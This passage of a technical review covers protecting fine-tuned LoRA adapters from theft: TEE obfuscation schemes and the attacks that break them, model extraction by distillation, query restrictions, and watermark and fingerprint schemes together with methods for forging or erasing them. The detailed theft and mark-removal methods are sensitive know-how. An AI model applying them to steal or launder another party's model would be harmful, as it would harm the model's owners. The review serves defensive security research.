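*CoreGuard* (Li et al., 2025) presented a later scheme and reported the best protection theoretically possible. Wang and colleagues did not test this scheme separately because, they say, it shuffles weights in the same way as TransLinkGuard, except that all layers share one order. They acknowledge that shuffling may still work for a model trained from scratch, because the thief would have no public version to compare it with.

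### ArrowCloak and the replies to it

Wang and colleagues also proposed a repair, ArrowCloak. Before shuffling, it scales each column of weights and adds a different multiple of one secret vector:

exposed column = p × original column + q × secret vector.

The numbers p and q vary between columns, so the columns no longer point in their original directions. The TEE can undo this with little computation, because it needs to multiply the input by only one secret vector. Against the same attack, ArrowCloak reduced the thief's advantage to 1.10 times on ordinary fine-tuned models and 1.01 times on the LoRA models.

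Unlike Li and colleagues, they measured running time, on a PC with an Intel TEE and an older Nvidia GPU. Processing one input with GPT-2 XL took 23.3 seconds entirely inside the TEE, 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak, and 4.3 seconds with a split system that doesn't hide the weights.

About a year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) showed how to defeat the repair in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. ArrowCloak adds the same secret vector to every column, which leaves a pattern across the whole matrix. An attacker can find this pattern with singular value decomposition and remove it, after which the columns again resemble those of the public base model. Liu and colleagues recovered at least 99.92% of the column order in six tests, without querying the protected model or using any training data. Their reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to almost 100%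 of test inputs.

They also rejected ArrowCloak's theoretical argument. Wang and colleagues had claimed that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors, a mathematical problem on which some modern encryption relies. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve that problem. Wang and colleagues had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equation in a form similar to the problem's, which does not establish how hard ArrowCloak is to break.

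Using more secret vectors weakens the attack but takes more computation. On a BERT model that classifies film reviews, Liu and colleagues' copy agreed with the original 95.5% of the time when the scheme used 64 secret vectors and 48% of the time when it used 512, which is about as good as guessing between two possible answers. Correcting for 512 vectors in a 768 by 768 matrix takes 2 × 768 × 512 = 786,432 multiplications for each input. The original matrix multiplication takes 589,824, so doing it inside the TEE without hiding anything would take fewer multiplications.

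The attack that Zhou and colleagues used against NNSplitter and LoRO in September 2026 also worked on TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak. The stolen models averaged 90.6% and 90.3% accuracy, respectively, almost as high as without protection.

Zhou and colleagues proposed another repair, which blends several rows and columns of weights instead of only moving or rescaling them. It reduced the stolen models' average accuracy to 62.2%, about the same as retraining the public model on the same small dataset, and took about as long to run as ArrowCloak. But they tested it only against the attack they had designed for the older schemes. They do not claim that it would withstand others, and ArrowCloak also looked secure until someone designed an attack specifically for it.

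### Reused masks

Saini and colleagues found a different weakness that doesn't depend on a public base model. As in Refael and colleagues' system, calculating a fresh mask's contribution takes as much work as the multiplication that the TEE offloads to the GPU. In a test with Llama-3-8B and a short prompt, this would have made users wait 187 seconds for the first word of an answer.

Calculating the contributions of a few masks in advance and mixing those masks in random proportions reduced the wait to 3.61 seconds. But if the TEE stores ten masks, every mixture is a combination of the same ten lists of numbers. A device owner who can send chosen inputs to the TEE can learn the pattern and cancel it out, which exposes the secret order.

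Saini and colleagues simulated this attack on a system modelled on TransLinkGuard. The attack took about six minutes for each layer of Llama-3-8B, or a little over three hours for all 32. The stolen model scored 82.34% on a maths test, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the original, because it no longer waited for the TEE. Storing more masks only made the attack take longer.

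TransLinkGuard's design allows a producer to use each mask only once, but this is hard to sustain. For Llama-3-8B, the masks for one token and their contributions occupy about 2.4 MB across all layers, so a TEE with 128 MB could hold enough for at most 56 tokens, or a few sentences. The TEE could store more masks and contributions in encrypted form outside its own memory, but calculating them would still take over two seconds per token on the tested processor.

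Reuse can also undermine integrity. TransLinkGuard is meant to prevent theft, not tampering, so a device owner could still make the GPU return altered results. Two other systems, SOTER and TSQP, check for altered results by mixing in test inputs with known answers. But they build all their tests from ten stored inputs, so Saini and colleagues could recognise the tests, answer them correctly, and tamper with everything else.

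*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) states that existing schemes with security guarantees are slow, while the fast ones are insecure. It proposes another scheme.

### Running the whole model in protected hardware

Newer server processors make this choice unnecessary because their TEEs are large enough for a complete model. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect many gigabytes of memory by encrypting data before it leaves the chip. Some Nvidia GPUs extend the protection to the matrix multiplications. The weights are then readable only inside protected hardware, so a thief has no scrambled copy to compare with the base model. However, Liu and colleagues note that mature support is mostly limited to recent Nvidia server chips. The approach therefore suits a producer who runs a module in someone else's data centre, but not one who needs to protect it on a customer's phone.

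The producer checks the machine by remote attestation before sending it the module's decryption key. The exchange typically works like this:

1. The producer sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The TEE creates a key pair. The hardware hashes the software it has loaded, then signs the hash, the random number and the TEE's public key.
3. The producer checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the hash matches software it has approved.
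4. The producer encrypts the module's decryption key with the TEE's public key and sends it.

The random number prevents an operator from replaying an old statement. Including the public key in the statement prevents the operator from showing the producer a genuine TEE and then diverting the decryption key to another machine.

The slowdown is small compared with that of split systems. Samsung Research (2026) reported that models with four or eight bits per weight ran about 10% slower in a protected virtual machine on a device. That figure is not for a protected GPU, but 2024 benchmarks of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs found a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model queries, caused mainly by encrypted traffic between the processor and the GPU.

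The main weakness is physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted data. These processors always encrypt the same value at the same memory address in the same way, so the researchers could see when values repeated. They used these patterns to recover secret keys, including keys that sign attestation statements.

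A stolen attestation key can do more damage than a leak from one machine. Its holder can make an unprotected computer pass as a TEE, and a producer who trusts the false attestation will send that computer the module's decryption key. Protected Nvidia GPUs are affected too, because they rely on the processor's TEE. Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

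Attestation therefore gives strong protection against remote intruders and other tenants in a well-guarded data centre, but much less against an operator who owns the building and wants to steal the module. TransLinkGuard and its successors share this weakness because they all assume that the TEE is secure.

### Keeping only the adapter in the TEE

If the base model is public, only the adapter needs to stay secret. A node can then keep the two separate and split Wx + BAx, computing Wx on the GPU and BAx in the TEE. A 10 MB adapter for Llama-2-7B would fit in the secure memory of many phones. The adapter also needs far less arithmetic than the base model, and the GPU would hold no scrambled adapter weights for a thief to decode.

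The TEE and the device's GPU still have to exchange results, so, as with LoREnc's key, a device owner who records enough inputs and results can work out BA. The TEE can mask the values, but then it again has to calculate each mask's contribution. Although W is public, the TEE can't give that calculation to the GPU without revealing the mask.

One such system is LoRATEE, which *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes as keeping private adapters in a TEE while an untrusted GPU runs the base model's layers.

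Frequent exchanges with the TEE also take time. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces these exchanges by protecting only some of a model's adapters. During training, it adds noise to individual adapters and uses reinforcement learning to rank them by how much each would help a thief. The ones that would help most go into the TEE in compressed form, and the rest run unprotected on the GPU.

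This made the model two to three times faster than earlier split systems and used a quarter of the TEE memory. A thief's copy reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the TEE protected every adapter. But the ranking is only as reliable as the attack used to produce it, so a thief with a better method might get more out of the exposed adapters, as happened with the columns that TransLinkGuard left intact.

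*Bilateral Protection* takes the simpler approach of running both the base model and the adapter inside an Intel TDX virtual machine, without a GPU. It is meant for cases where a specialist owns the adapter, a client has sensitive prompts, and neither trusts the cloud operator. The specialist and the client check the machine's attestation separately. The specialist then releases the key to the adapter, and the client sends the prompts.

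The system also has to confirm that the adapter is in use. A node can load a valid adapter and still run the plain base model if the scaling factor is zero. Attestation that covers only the adapter's weights would not detect this.

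## Copying an adapter through the service that runs it

Even if a TEE hides an adapter's weights, a customer can train an imitation on the service's answers. Researchers call this model extraction. The training step is ordinary distillation, which companies also use to make small models from their own large ones.

How much an answer gives away depends on its form. For a photograph of a bird, a service might return only the label "crow", or it might return 70% crow, 25% raven and 5% blackbird. From the scores, a copy also learns which species the original finds similar. If pᵢ is the service's score for class i and qᵢ is the copy's, training typically minimises

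−(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + … + pₙ ln qₙ),

which is smallest when the two sets of scores match. If the service returns only a label, the thief sets that class's p to 1 and the rest to 0.

A thief who can download the adapter's base model already has most of what the service runs. The copied adapter doesn't need the original matrices B and A, or even the same product BA, if the base model gives similar enough answers with it.

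### StolenLoRA

In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of theft on image classifiers. They trained rank-4 LoRA adapters for ViT-Base, a public vision model, on five datasets. Their thief knows the class names but has none of the training images, and can send the service 10,000 queries.

The thief uses synthetic images. A language model writes varied descriptions of each class, with different backgrounds, angles and lighting, and an image generator turns them into pictures. Without the language model, the copy's accuracy on a dataset of indoor scenes fell from 82.4% to 74.7%. In some earlier attacks, the thief searched large collections of real photographs for suitable ones. In others, the thief trained an image generator from scratch, which can take millions of queries. With 10,000 queries, one such attack produced copies with less than 3% accuracy on every dataset.

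Wang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which synthetic images to use as queries. The simpler one chooses them at random. The other uses the provisional label each image has from the class description used to generate it. If the partly trained copy predicts that label with at least 95% confidence, the image goes into the training set without a query. The queries are used for the images on which the copy's confidence is lowest.

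These are the accuracies of the originals and the copies:

| Dataset | Original | Same base model, random queries | Same base model, selected queries | Different base model, selected queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% | 50.1% |
| Objects | 94.5% | 87.6% | 89.3% | 65.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 82.4% | 82.6% | 65.1% |
| Food | 91.1% | 79.0% | 80.6% | 44.5% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 93.7% | 87.5% | 61.2% |

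Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the copy's accuracy divided by the original's. The highest rate was 96.6%, for indoor scenes, when the thief used the same base model as the service. In the abstract, this figure seems to cover thieves with a different base model too, but their best rate was 76.1%. Selecting queries rather than sending random ones helped thieves with a different base model on every dataset, but it hurt those with the same base model on birds and flowers.

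When the thief uses the same base model as the service, much of the attack's success probably comes from that model. KnockoffNets, an older attack that queries the service with real photographs, also reached 79.2% on indoor scenes in this setting, and its 82.5% on food beat StolenLoRA. With a different base model, it reached only 41.8% on indoor scenes. The main results also don't measure how much the thief learned from the service beyond what the class names and the public model would have supplied.

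Returning only labels did not stop the attack. With the same base model and random queries, the copy's accuracy on birds fell from 75.4% to 67.0%. With a different base model, the copy's accuracy on objects rose from 51.8% to 56.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels may have kept that copy from overfitting the synthetic images.

A good copy of an adapter may still behave differently outside its task. Wang and colleagues trained a copy on the original's training data but with a different base model. The copy's scores differed more from the original's on unrelated images than on task images.

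### What the scores reveal about the adapter

A customer may also be able to find out what kind of adapter a service uses. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, ran the same inputs through a service and its public base model and calculated

difference = service's scores − base model's scores.

Suppose the service gives three possible answers the scores (2.0, 0.5, −1.0), and the base model gives them (1.2, 0.9, −0.8). The difference is (0.8, −0.4, −0.2). If the customer has exactly the right base model, all of this difference comes from the fine-tuning. Ran and colleagues' membership attack relies on a similar comparison.

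Yao and colleagues summarised these differences over many inputs, using measures such as their size and how often the ranking of the answers changed. They trained a classifier to recognise four kinds of fine-tuning, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right in 8 of 12 tests on BERT and 21 of 24 on RoBERTa, two older language models. Several tests reused the same fine-tuned model with different inputs, so they provide less independent evidence than the totals suggest.

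The rank was harder to recognise. The classifier chose between low, medium and high ranks, and was right in eight of nine tests on BERT. On DeBERTa, another language model, it was right in eight of nine tests for one task but four of nine for another, and the second result could be due to guessing.

Unfamiliar adapters can also mislead the customer. Yao and colleagues built a detector to flag adapters unlike the LoRA adapters in its training data. It did not flag the adapter in any of the 15 tests with DoRA, a close relative of LoRA, or in any of the 15 with LoRA plus a retrained output layer. In nearly all of these tests, the classifier gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence.

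The method also has trouble with chatbots. When the service and the base model generate text freely, their outputs soon diverge, so later scores reflect different preceding words as well as the adapter. The classifier was right in only 6 of 12 tests on such text. When Yao and colleagues limited Llama-3.1-8B to a one-token answer, it was right in all 36 tests. Those tests still required the scores for possible tokens, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

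The clearest result came from testing whether two services run the same private adapter. Yao and colleagues compared adapters that had the same base model, task and rank and differed only in their training runs. On five services not used to develop the method, the AUC was 0.940 (uncertainty range 0.889 to 1.000). A threshold that caught 95% of true matches also wrongly matched 10% of the other pairs.

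An owner could use this method to look for a stolen adapter without watermarking it first. But if the owner checked 1,000 similar services and one of them ran the adapter, a 10% error rate would produce about 100 false matches. The method might narrow the search, but a match by itself would be weak evidence of theft.

### Why the copying results differ

Yao and colleagues also tested whether recognising the kind of adapter helps a thief copy it. The task was MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing gives about 33%. All the copies had the same query budget:

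| Model | Accuracy | Agreement with the original | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original adapter | 72.2% | 100% | – |
| Copy using the inferred structure | 35.6% | 37.7% | 1 |
| Copy using the true structure | 33.2% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Ordinary distillation into a complete model | 33.3% | 33.9% | 0.6 |
| Distillation, then conversion to an adapter | 51.7% | 56.3% | 4.46 |

Even with the true structure, the copy performed at chance level, so recognizing the structure better would not have helped here. The best copy also had by far the most training, so the others may have had too little.

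A separate experiment on MNLI gave much better copies, so the poor results in the table don't show that adapters for MNLI are hard to copy. With the largest query budget, the copy using the inferred structure agreed with its original 81.1% of the time, compared with 79.1% for ordinary distillation and 77.4% for a copy with the wrong structure. But in all three runs, copying with the inferred structure needed 200 queries to reach 80% agreement, while ordinary distillation needed 100.

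StolenLoRA distils the service's answers into a new adapter and improves the choice of inputs, without inferring the original adapter's structure. Yao and colleagues' negative result concerns the shortcut of inferring that structure. Both papers are therefore compatible with the view that ordinary distillation can work well and that knowing the adapter's structure adds little.

The results for services that return only labels are also compatible. With labels alone, Yao and colleagues' method could recognise the kind of adapter no better than chance, because it needs the scores. StolenLoRA tested whether a thief could train a copy from labels, which Yao and colleagues did not test.

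The papers also measure success differently. By StolenLoRA's definition, Yao and colleagues' best copy in the table has a success rate of 51.7/72.2, or 72%. This is within the range that StolenLoRA achieved with a different base model. But a model that guesses on MNLI would already have a success rate of 46%, compared with about 2% on the 67 classes of indoor scenes. A fairer comparison counts only accuracy above guessing:

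(copy − guessing) / (original − guessing).

This gives 47% for Yao and colleagues' best copy, 6% for the copy using the inferred structure, and 97% for StolenLoRA's best copy of the indoor-scenes adapter.

The rest of the gap may come from the tasks. ViT-Base had already learned to classify many labelled photographs, so recognising a kitchen or a library probably required only a small change. BERT had learned mainly by predicting missing words, which is less like judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

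Language tasks can still be vulnerable if the thief has enough information. *VeilTune* includes attacks on adapters for RTE, a smaller test similar to MNLI. The thief took part in the adapter's training, knew its base model and layout, and in some cases saw values from inside the model. The copies agreed with the originals 83% to 93% of the time, depending on the training protocol, while a model trained only on the thief's own examples agreed at most 72% of the time. On three easier tasks, such a model already agreed up to 92% of the time, so the leaked values added less.

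With services that return only text, a thief also has to decide what counts as a copy. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Llama-3.3-70B's answers to 1,000 queries. One of the six attacks they compared reached 61.1% average accuracy on standard tests, which was close to the best, but its answers were the least similar to the original's. With 10,000 queries, the same attack produced a less accurate copy. These were complete models, so the results apply only indirectly to adapters, but they show that neither more queries nor a good test score guarantees close imitation.

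### What restrictions cost honest users

| Restriction | Effect on a thief | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding scores to two decimals | Can recognise the adapter's structure as well as before | Almost none |
| Returning only labels | Cannot recognise the structure, but can still make a copy | No confidence scores |
| Adding strong noise | Copies fall from about 60% to 50% accuracy | The service falls from 64% to 47% accuracy |
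| Limiting queries | Needs more time or more accounts | Heavy users run into the limit |
| Switching between two adapters | Copies lose roughly 10 to 50 percentage points | Answers can vary between requests |

A service can return less detail with each prediction, such as only the label. This does not affect customers who would ignore the scores, but it is a real loss for a clinic that wants to send uncertain cases to a doctor. Yao and colleagues report the size of this loss inconsistently, with a 0.167 drop in usefulness in one comparison and none in another. In their tests, showing only the highest scores did not hide the adapter's structure. Rounding those scores more coarsely reduced accuracy at identifying the kind of adapter to chance, but lowered usefulness by about 10%. They did not test whether rounding makes an adapter harder to copy.

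*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding random noise to the scores that a provider returns to accounts it suspects of copying. In one test, the noise reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%, but three copies trained on the noisy answers reached 49.3% to 51.5%. The copies were slightly more accurate than the service a wrongly suspected customer would get, because the noise partly averaged out over the many training images.

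A thief can remove more of the noise by sending each image several times and averaging the scores. With 16 repetitions, a copy reached 60.4%, practically the same as without the defence. Caliber can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same image. The thief then has to make many slightly different versions of each image, which takes more effort but is still possible.

The trade-off was worse when a language model answered multiple-choice questions. Without the defence, three smaller models gained 3 to 7 percentage points by learning from its answers. Strong noise eliminated the gains of two of them and reduced the third's to about two points, but it also lowered the service's own accuracy from 72.0% to 53.1%. That loss seems hard to justify unless the provider rarely suspects honest customers.

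If a service returns only labels, noise can protect the model only by making some labels wrong. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) describes tests in which a service for classifying network data changed its predictions 10% of the time. This made the service less accurate for everyone, and the copying attack was still difficult to stop.

**Query limits.** A limit of 1,000 queries a day would stretch a 10,000-query attack to ten days, but a thief with ten accounts could finish in one. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of copying campaigns that used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, and many honest business customers would make more than that.

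A provider can instead look for suspicious queries and restrict only the accounts that send them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, two detectors recognised an attack that generated questions from templates and follow-ups, but they could barely distinguish ordinary use from an attack that drew its questions from existing datasets.

**Varied adapters.** The StolenLoRA paper also proposes a defence. Wang and colleagues trained two adapters, A and B, together by minimising

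error of A + error of B − λ × difference between their scores,

and had the service choose one at random for each query. A larger λ makes the adapters' answers more different, but puts less weight on accuracy. On the bird dataset with the same base model, the defence reduced KnockoffNets' accuracy from 70.9% to 20.8%. StolenLoRA lost about 23 percentage points with random queries but fewer than ten with selected queries, which left a copy with roughly 64% accuracy.

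An honest customer who sends the same photograph twice may get two different answers. A thief could exploit this by repeating queries and averaging the results, but the experiments did not test this. The service could avoid both problems by always using the same adapter for the same image, as Caliber does with its noise. Slightly altered images might still reach the other adapter, however. *MISLEADER* (2025) instead averages the answers of several different models. This gives customers consistent answers, but the provider has to run every model for each request.

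## Watermarks that identify a stolen adapter

An owner can hide a watermark in an adapter before releasing it, then look for that mark in a suspected copy. The watermark gives the owner evidence after a theft, but it does not stop anyone from copying, running or selling the adapter. Restricting a service's answers makes copying harder but does not help the owner recognise a stolen adapter. Comparing the scores of two services can suggest a match but gives only weak evidence of theft.

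### SEAL's hidden passport

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, hide the mark in the adapter's weights. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes the base model's weights W by BA. SEAL places a fixed secret matrix C, called a passport, between the two factors:

W′ = W + BCA.

C has r rows and r columns. Training adjusts B and A around it but never changes C itself. Before release, the owner splits the passport into two matrices, C = C₁C₂, and absorbs them into the factors:

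B′ = BC₁ and A′ = C₂A.

The public file contains only B′ and A′, so it has the same layout as any other LoRA adapter. The owner keeps B, C and A private. Here is an example with 2 by 2 matrices:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Passport, C | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Released change, BCA | 1, 6 | 0, 6 |

To look for the passport, the owner calculates B⁻¹(BCA)A⁻¹, which cancels B and A. In the example, this means dividing the second row of the released change by 2 and the second column by 3, which gives back C. In real adapters, B and A are not square, so the owner uses pseudo-inverses, which also recover C. With an unrelated adapter, the result would not resemble C.

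Oh and colleagues count the mark as found if an unrelated matrix would match at least as well less than 0.05% of the time. That limit is strict enough for checking one suspect adapter, but an owner who searched 100,000 public adapters would expect about 50 false matches and would need a stricter limit.

The effect on quality depends on the passport. When the passport consisted of normally distributed random numbers, average accuracy on eight common-sense tests was higher than with ordinary LoRA on all five base models, by 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points. With another kind of passport, it was 0.9 points lower on Gemma-2B and 2.2 points lower on Mistral-7B. On tests with images and text, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 63.1%, which Oh and colleagues call comparable. Training an adapter for Llama-2-7B took 19.6 hours instead of 12.

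In tests, the mark remained detectable until 99.9% of the adapter's weights were set to zero, which ruined the adapter. It also survived further training on the same data or on a different task. Even in the weakest case, an unrelated matrix had only about a 9 in a million chance of matching the mark as closely.

### Rival claims to the same adapter

Finding the passport can convince the owner that an adapter was stolen, but a court should not accept it as proof, because a thief can forge one. The thief invents a passport D, keeps A′ unchanged, and calculates B″ = B′D⁻¹. Then B″DA′ = B′A′, so the forged passport fits the released file as well as the real one does.

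Oh and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a different test for disputes. During training, the owner switches at random between C and a second passport, so that B and A learn to work with either. The second passport never appears in the public file. A claimant has to submit both, and the verifier checks two conditions:

1. The first passport reproduces the disputed adapter.
2. Replacing it with the second changes the adapter's accuracy by no more than a set limit.

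The owner's two passports gave accuracies of 82.2% and 82.7% on Llama-2-7B, and 84.2% and 87.9% on Mistral-7B. Oh and colleagues used the differences between the two passports' accuracies as the limits. They then blended the real second passport with a forger's matrix, and accuracy dropped sharply once the forger's share exceeded 60%.

A thief may have an easier way to pass. The test as written requires the two passports to produce different adapters, but not very different ones, so the thief could submit D and 1.01 × D. The second passport would make the adapter's change 1% stronger, which would probably have almost no effect on accuracy. Oh and colleagues prove that two different passports cannot produce exactly the same adapter from the same full-rank factors, but the thief doesn't need identical adapters to pass. A verifier could close this gap by requiring the passports to be unrelated.

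The first condition can also lead the published procedure to reject the real owner's claim. If the thief retrains the stolen adapter slightly, the owner's matrices no longer reproduce it exactly. To avoid this, the verifier would have to accept a close match.

The owner could more simply sign a hash of the passports and have it publicly timestamped before releasing the adapter, since a thief could not produce an earlier record. *CHIP* (2025) describes a related defence for neural network passports in general. It derives the owner's signature from a hash of the passport, so a forger cannot work backwards from the signature to a matching passport.

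No independent attack on SEAL seems to have been published, so the evidence for its robustness comes from its designers.

### LoRAGuard: a mark in the adapter's behaviour

To check for a SEAL watermark, the owner needs the suspected adapter's weights, which a thief who only offers the adapter through a service will not hand over. In *LoRAGuard*, Lv, Xiahou and colleagues (2025) train the adapter to give a chosen answer when the input contains a secret trigger, so the owner can check a service by sending it queries containing the trigger.

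Such marks often fail when users combine several adapters. They also fail when users subtract an adapter to make a model forget something, for example to reduce toxic output, because subtraction reverses the mark too. LoRAGuard therefore has one mark for each operation. If T is the useful change, P the mark for addition and N the mark for subtraction, the owner releases

T + P − N.

Adding this to the base model gives W + T + P − N, in which P works normally. Subtracting it gives W − T − P + N, in which N works normally.

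Lv and colleagues trained the marks with three other adapters in place, switching some of them off at random, to prepare the marks for combination with other adapters. Adapters made of random noise worked about as well in this training as real ones, which helps when a base model is too new to have many public adapters.

One test used an adapter that helps Flan-T5-large, a language model, classify film reviews. The trigger "rdc" made the model answer "negative" when the adapter was added, and "tfv" made it answer "positive" when the adapter was subtracted. With three other adapters added, both watermarks worked every time, and ordinary accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points. With nine others, one watermark still worked every time and the other worked 68% of the time, but the model's ordinary accuracy had fallen to 59%, so a thief would have had little reason to use it.

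The marks also worked in 97% to 100% of cases on the image generator Stable Diffusion, where the triggers produce a particular drawing style. That result is based on human judgements of 36 images.

Lv and colleagues do not report how often an unmarked model would pass the test. This rate matters when there are only two possible answers, because even an unmarked model will call some reviews negative. An owner should test the model on many clearly positive reviews, with and without the trigger, and compare the answers.

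### AuthenLoRA and LoRA-Key: marks in generated images

An owner who finds a suspicious picture online may not know which service made it, and so can't send that service a trigger. *AuthenLoRA* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts a faint pattern into every image that the adapter helps to generate. It first trains an encoder that turns a 48-bit message into a pattern and a decoder that reads the message back, then trains the adapter to produce the desired style and the pattern together.

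The adapter's update has the form BSA, where S is a diagonal matrix calculated from the message. Unlike SEAL's passport, S can be changed after training, so the owner can give each customer a copy with a different message. The owner could then trace a leaked image to the customer whose copy generated it.

To check an image, the owner counts how many of the 48 decoded bits match. If unmarked images gave random bits, the chance of at least 40 matches would be 1.7 in a million, and of at least 41, 0.3 in a million. To keep false positives to at most one in a million, the owner therefore needs a threshold of 41 matches. With this threshold, Shi and colleagues detected the mark in 100% of unaltered images and 96% of images after changes such as compression and blurring. Image quality was about the same as without the mark.

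The one-in-a-million rate was calculated by assuming random bits, not measured. In a separate test of whether an image contained any message, the decoder wrongly found one in 1.15% of unmarked images, down from 100% before Shi and colleagues trained it to return only zeros for such images. An owner should therefore avoid messages that are nearly all zeros.

The mark also needs a large adapter. The standard version has rank 320 and takes up 413 MB. The detection rate was still 100% at rank 64 (83 MB), but it was zero at rank 32.

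AuthenLoRA requires new training for each adapter, which takes a lot of computation for a creator who publishes many. *LoRA-Key* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) instead trains one watermark adapter, K, and adds it to each of the creator's adapters. Ignoring scaling factors, the marked model's weights are W + T + K, where W is the base model's weights and T is the useful change made by one of the creator's adapters.

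K has to leave the images' content alone, whichever adapter it joins. At each training step, Wang and colleagues calculate the direction g that most affects the mark and the direction h that most affects the content. They then remove the part of g that lies along h:

g − (g·h / h·h)h.

For g = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4).

They compared the two methods on ten adapters, again with a limit of one false positive in a million:

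| | AuthenLoRA | LoRA-Key |
|---|---|---|
| Time to mark one adapter | 15.4 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Time to mark ten adapters | 153.7 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Detection, unaltered images | 91% | 99% |
| Detection, altered images | 81% | 99% |

AuthenLoRA's detection rates are lower here than in Shi and colleagues' tests. The comparison is not neutral, because Wang and colleagues were testing a competitor and used a slightly different base model and different prompts. LoRA-Key slightly reduced image quality. FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, rose from 17.5 to 18.7 for adapters that depict particular subjects and from 18.1 to 20.6 for artistic styles.

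Reusing K creates a risk that Wang and colleagues did not test. A thief who collects several of a creator's adapters could try to recover K by looking for what they have in common, much as Horwitz and colleagues recovered a private base model from its fine-tuned versions. The thief could then subtract K from a stolen adapter, or add it to an adapter that makes offensive images so that the creator seems responsible for them.

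### LoRA-FP: one fingerprint for related models

A company may fine-tune many models from the same base model. *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint adapter that is trained once on the base model and then merged into each derived model with the same architecture. The fingerprint is a set of secret prompts with fixed replies.

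WizardMath-7B, a model derived from Llama-2-7B, gave the right reply to every secret prompt after it was merged with a fingerprint adapter trained on Llama-2-7B. Neither Llama-2-7B nor WizardMath-7B gave any of these replies without the fingerprint. The transfer also worked every time in three other model families.

LoRA-FP marks complete models, but an owner can also train a fingerprint directly into an adapter. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) reports fingerprinting adapters for three base models. The owner needed at most two attempts to prove ownership, and performance fell by less than 2%.

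### Attempts to remove the marks

These are the designers' own results for two things that a thief might do:

| Scheme | Further training | Combination with others |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Mark survived one more pass | Not tested |
| LoRAGuard | Mark survived training on 1,500 examples | 68–100% success with nine other adapters |
| AuthenLoRA | Not tested | Over 90% of bits correct with five other adapters |
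| LoRA-Key | Tested only by changing the base model | At least 96% detection with five adapters in total |
| LoRA-FP | 0–90% of secret prompts still worked | Survived better than a fingerprint trained directly into the model |

How well LoRA-FP's fingerprints survived further training depended heavily on the new data. Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of fingerprint. After training on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of instructions and answers, 90% of the secret prompts still worked for one kind and 35% for the other. After training on 3,000 chatbot conversations from ShareGPT, 0% and 5% still worked.

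In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), another group retested the first kind, called IF, without LoRA-FP. IF's success rate after LoRA fine-tuning was 0% on two models and 40% on a third. By contrast, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* that ordinary fine-tuning removed none of the fingerprints they tested, including IF. They had planted the fingerprints by training all of the model's weights, a method Xu and colleagues also found more durable than LoRA-FP. Using a small adapter is convenient but seems to make the fingerprint less durable.

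**Combining models.** Fu and colleagues also showed how a thief can suppress a fingerprint without changing any weights, by running three models together instead of one. At each step, the system takes each model's 20 most likely next tokens and normally keeps only those that appear on at least two of the three lists. A secret reply usually comes from only one model, so it is filtered out. This suppressed every fingerprint in the main tests, and the combined system was at least as accurate as its best member. They did not test LoRA-FP itself, but they did test IF, one of the fingerprints it carries.

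*MEraser* (2025) describes an adapter that a thief can reuse to erase fingerprints from different models. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the method removed 90% to 100% of fingerprints but needed different settings for each kind of fingerprint. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) traces such failures partly to unnatural prompts and memorised replies, which a thief can recognise and filter out. It leaves attacks on marks in the weights, such as SEAL's, to future work.

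**Re-factorising** the adapter, which means replacing B′ and A′ with another pair that has the same product, should not affect any of the five schemes. SEAL's owner extracts the passport from the product B′A′, and the other four marks depend on the model's output, which also stays the same. Only Oh and colleagues tested a disguise of this kind. They rebuilt a rank-32 adapter for Gemma-2B at every rank from 31 down to 1 and could still detect the passport.

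**Imitation.** None of the five papers tests whether a mark survives when a thief trains a new adapter on the original's answers. SEAL's passport almost certainly would not survive, because the new adapter has its own matrices. The new adapter probably wouldn't learn to respond to a secret trigger either, since the thief's queries are unlikely to contain it. Lv and colleagues acknowledge the threat and suggest borrowing techniques that tie a mark more closely to the main task. Marks in images may be more likely to survive, because AuthenLoRA's adapter learns the pattern from marked training images and a thief's adapter might learn it from marked output.

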